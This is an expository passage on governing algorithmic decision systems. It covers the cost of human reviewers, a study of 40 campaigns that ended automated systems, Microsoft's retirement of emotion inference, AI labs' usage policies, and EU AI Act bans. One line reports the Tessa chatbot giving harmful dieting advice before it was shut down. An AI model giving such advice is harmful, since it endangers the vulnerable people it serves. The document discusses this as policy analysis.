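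These arrangements also need staff. If a model abstains on half of 20,000 applications a year, and each takes a person 30 minutes, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about three full-time jobs. In October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, had said the government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He was talking about AI agents in computer systems and security, not decisions about benefits or bail, and wanted to give the agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still favoured human involvement.

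The same shortage could affect decisions about people. If an agency approves a model on condition that staff review the hard cases, and then cuts the staff, the remaining reviewers may approve whatever the model outputs. The agency should budget for reviewers before it approves the model, and suspend the model if it can no longer pay for them.

Some alternatives need less labour. Wang and colleagues suggest ranking people by published categories, as many governments did to decide who got COVID-19 vaccines first, or holding a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A lottery suits college places or research grants better than bail, where it would mean jailing people at random.

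### Who stops a project, and why

Someone must have the power to act on a bad finding. The West Midlands ethics committee could only advise, whereas Amsterdam's elected council could end the city's pilot. When no one has that power, the decision often depends on outside pressure.

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 systems that people had campaigned to end. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after putting them into use. The researchers describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

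| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The public learns that a system exists or causes harm |
| Diagnosis | Critics collect evidence about it |
| Dissemination | They publicise their concerns |
| Dialogue | The owner responds, or refuses to |
| Decision | The owner or an authority keeps, repairs or ends the system |
| "Death" | The owner phases it out, and people may seek redress |

The time from public exposure to a decision against automation varied widely. The US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful dieting advice. In Pittsburgh, a predictive policing pilot ran for more than a year and a half before the public learned of it, and the city council banned predictive policing almost two years later. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story, four years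 into the project.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who did not know about them. Court cases were especially slow and expensive. Lawyers for people with disabilities in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

Systems were also harder to stop when other work depended on them. After a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, officials had to create a new process quickly. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend planning and budgeting for a replacement in advance. If people used to do the task, this means keeping enough trained staff to do it again.

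The study cannot show how often campaigns succeed. The researchers chose cases partly for their extensive public documentation, and stopped adding cases when no new themes appeared. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so the policing product PredPol counts as abandoned although other police departments still used it. They had to rely on public statements for organisations' motives, which may have included costs or pressure from shareholders.

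Johnson and colleagues also don't count how many cases began with an internal inspection. Amazon's hiring tool is the only clear example in their short descriptions of the 40 cases. A child welfare model in New Zealand is a partial example, because a minister halted it after concerns arose during a request for ethics approval. Most of the other cases began with users, journalists, campaigners, outside researchers or lawsuits.

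Internal inspection may stop more projects than the 40 cases suggest, because a team that quietly drops a model before release usually leaves nothing for researchers to find. The public knows about the community tension project only because West Midlands Police presented it to a committee that published its minutes. The 40 cases are better evidence of how outsiders end systems that organisations would otherwise have kept.

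### Company reviews, usage policies and bans

A few companies have publicly explained their internal decisions. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face analysis service that were meant to infer people's emotions, gender and age. Natasha Crampton, who led its responsible AI office, said experts inside and outside the company had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people. More photographs would not have resolved the disagreement about emotions, because it concerned the definition of what was being predicted. Microsoft kept the technology for some uses, such as an app for blind people.

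In 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft had concluded that the system would make more mistakes with women and minorities because its training images were mostly of white men. Better training images might have reduced these errors. The refusal applied to this use rather than to facial recognition in general, and Microsoft did agree to supply the technology to a prison, where it thought the limited setting made it safer.

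AI laboratories have a different problem. They sell general models and cannot inspect every task customers might use them for, so they mostly rely on usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and law enforcement without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review outputs in several high-risk areas, including law, health care and insurance, before they reached the people affected. Such rules require human involvement even if no one has shown that the model is unfit for the task. But they depend on customers having enough reviewers, and a laboratory may not be able to tell whether a reviewer reads each case or just clicks "approve".

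Legislators can rule out a use for everyone. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses since 2 February 2025. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the second ban considerably, and the ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

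A ban spares people from having to prove the same harm again for each product. Johnson and colleagues found that creating explicit bans took far less time than challenging systems under existing laws. But a ban applies to later models that might not share the original fault, so legislators need to be fairly confident that the fault lies in the task or the use itself.

### Recording what would reopen the question

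An organisation that stops a project should write down what it tried and why it stopped. The record needs to include the exact question, the target, the data, the methods, the scores and how they compared with the pass mark. Without these details, a new team may repeat the work, or give up on a task because of a fault that someone could now fix.

The evidence that would justify another attempt depends on the reason for stopping:

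| Reason for stopping | What would justify another attempt |
|---|---|
| The model was poor | A different method that passes the same test |
| The inputs contained too little signal | A new source of information about each case |
| The target was wrong | A record closer to what the decision is about |
| People disagreed about values | A decision by a body with the authority to make it |
| There were too few reviewers | Money and trained staff |

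A more capable model is a reason to reopen the first kind of case. It is a weaker reason to reopen the second, unless the new model can use information that earlier ones could not, such as written notes. It changes very little in the other three.

The record should be available to other possible buyers, because a rejected product can reappear elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

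The organisation must also decide what to do about people whom the system has already judged. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, owners who abandoned a system after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. British exam boards were an exception. In 2020, after protests against grades that an algorithm had assigned, they withdrew the grades and replaced them with teachers' assessments.
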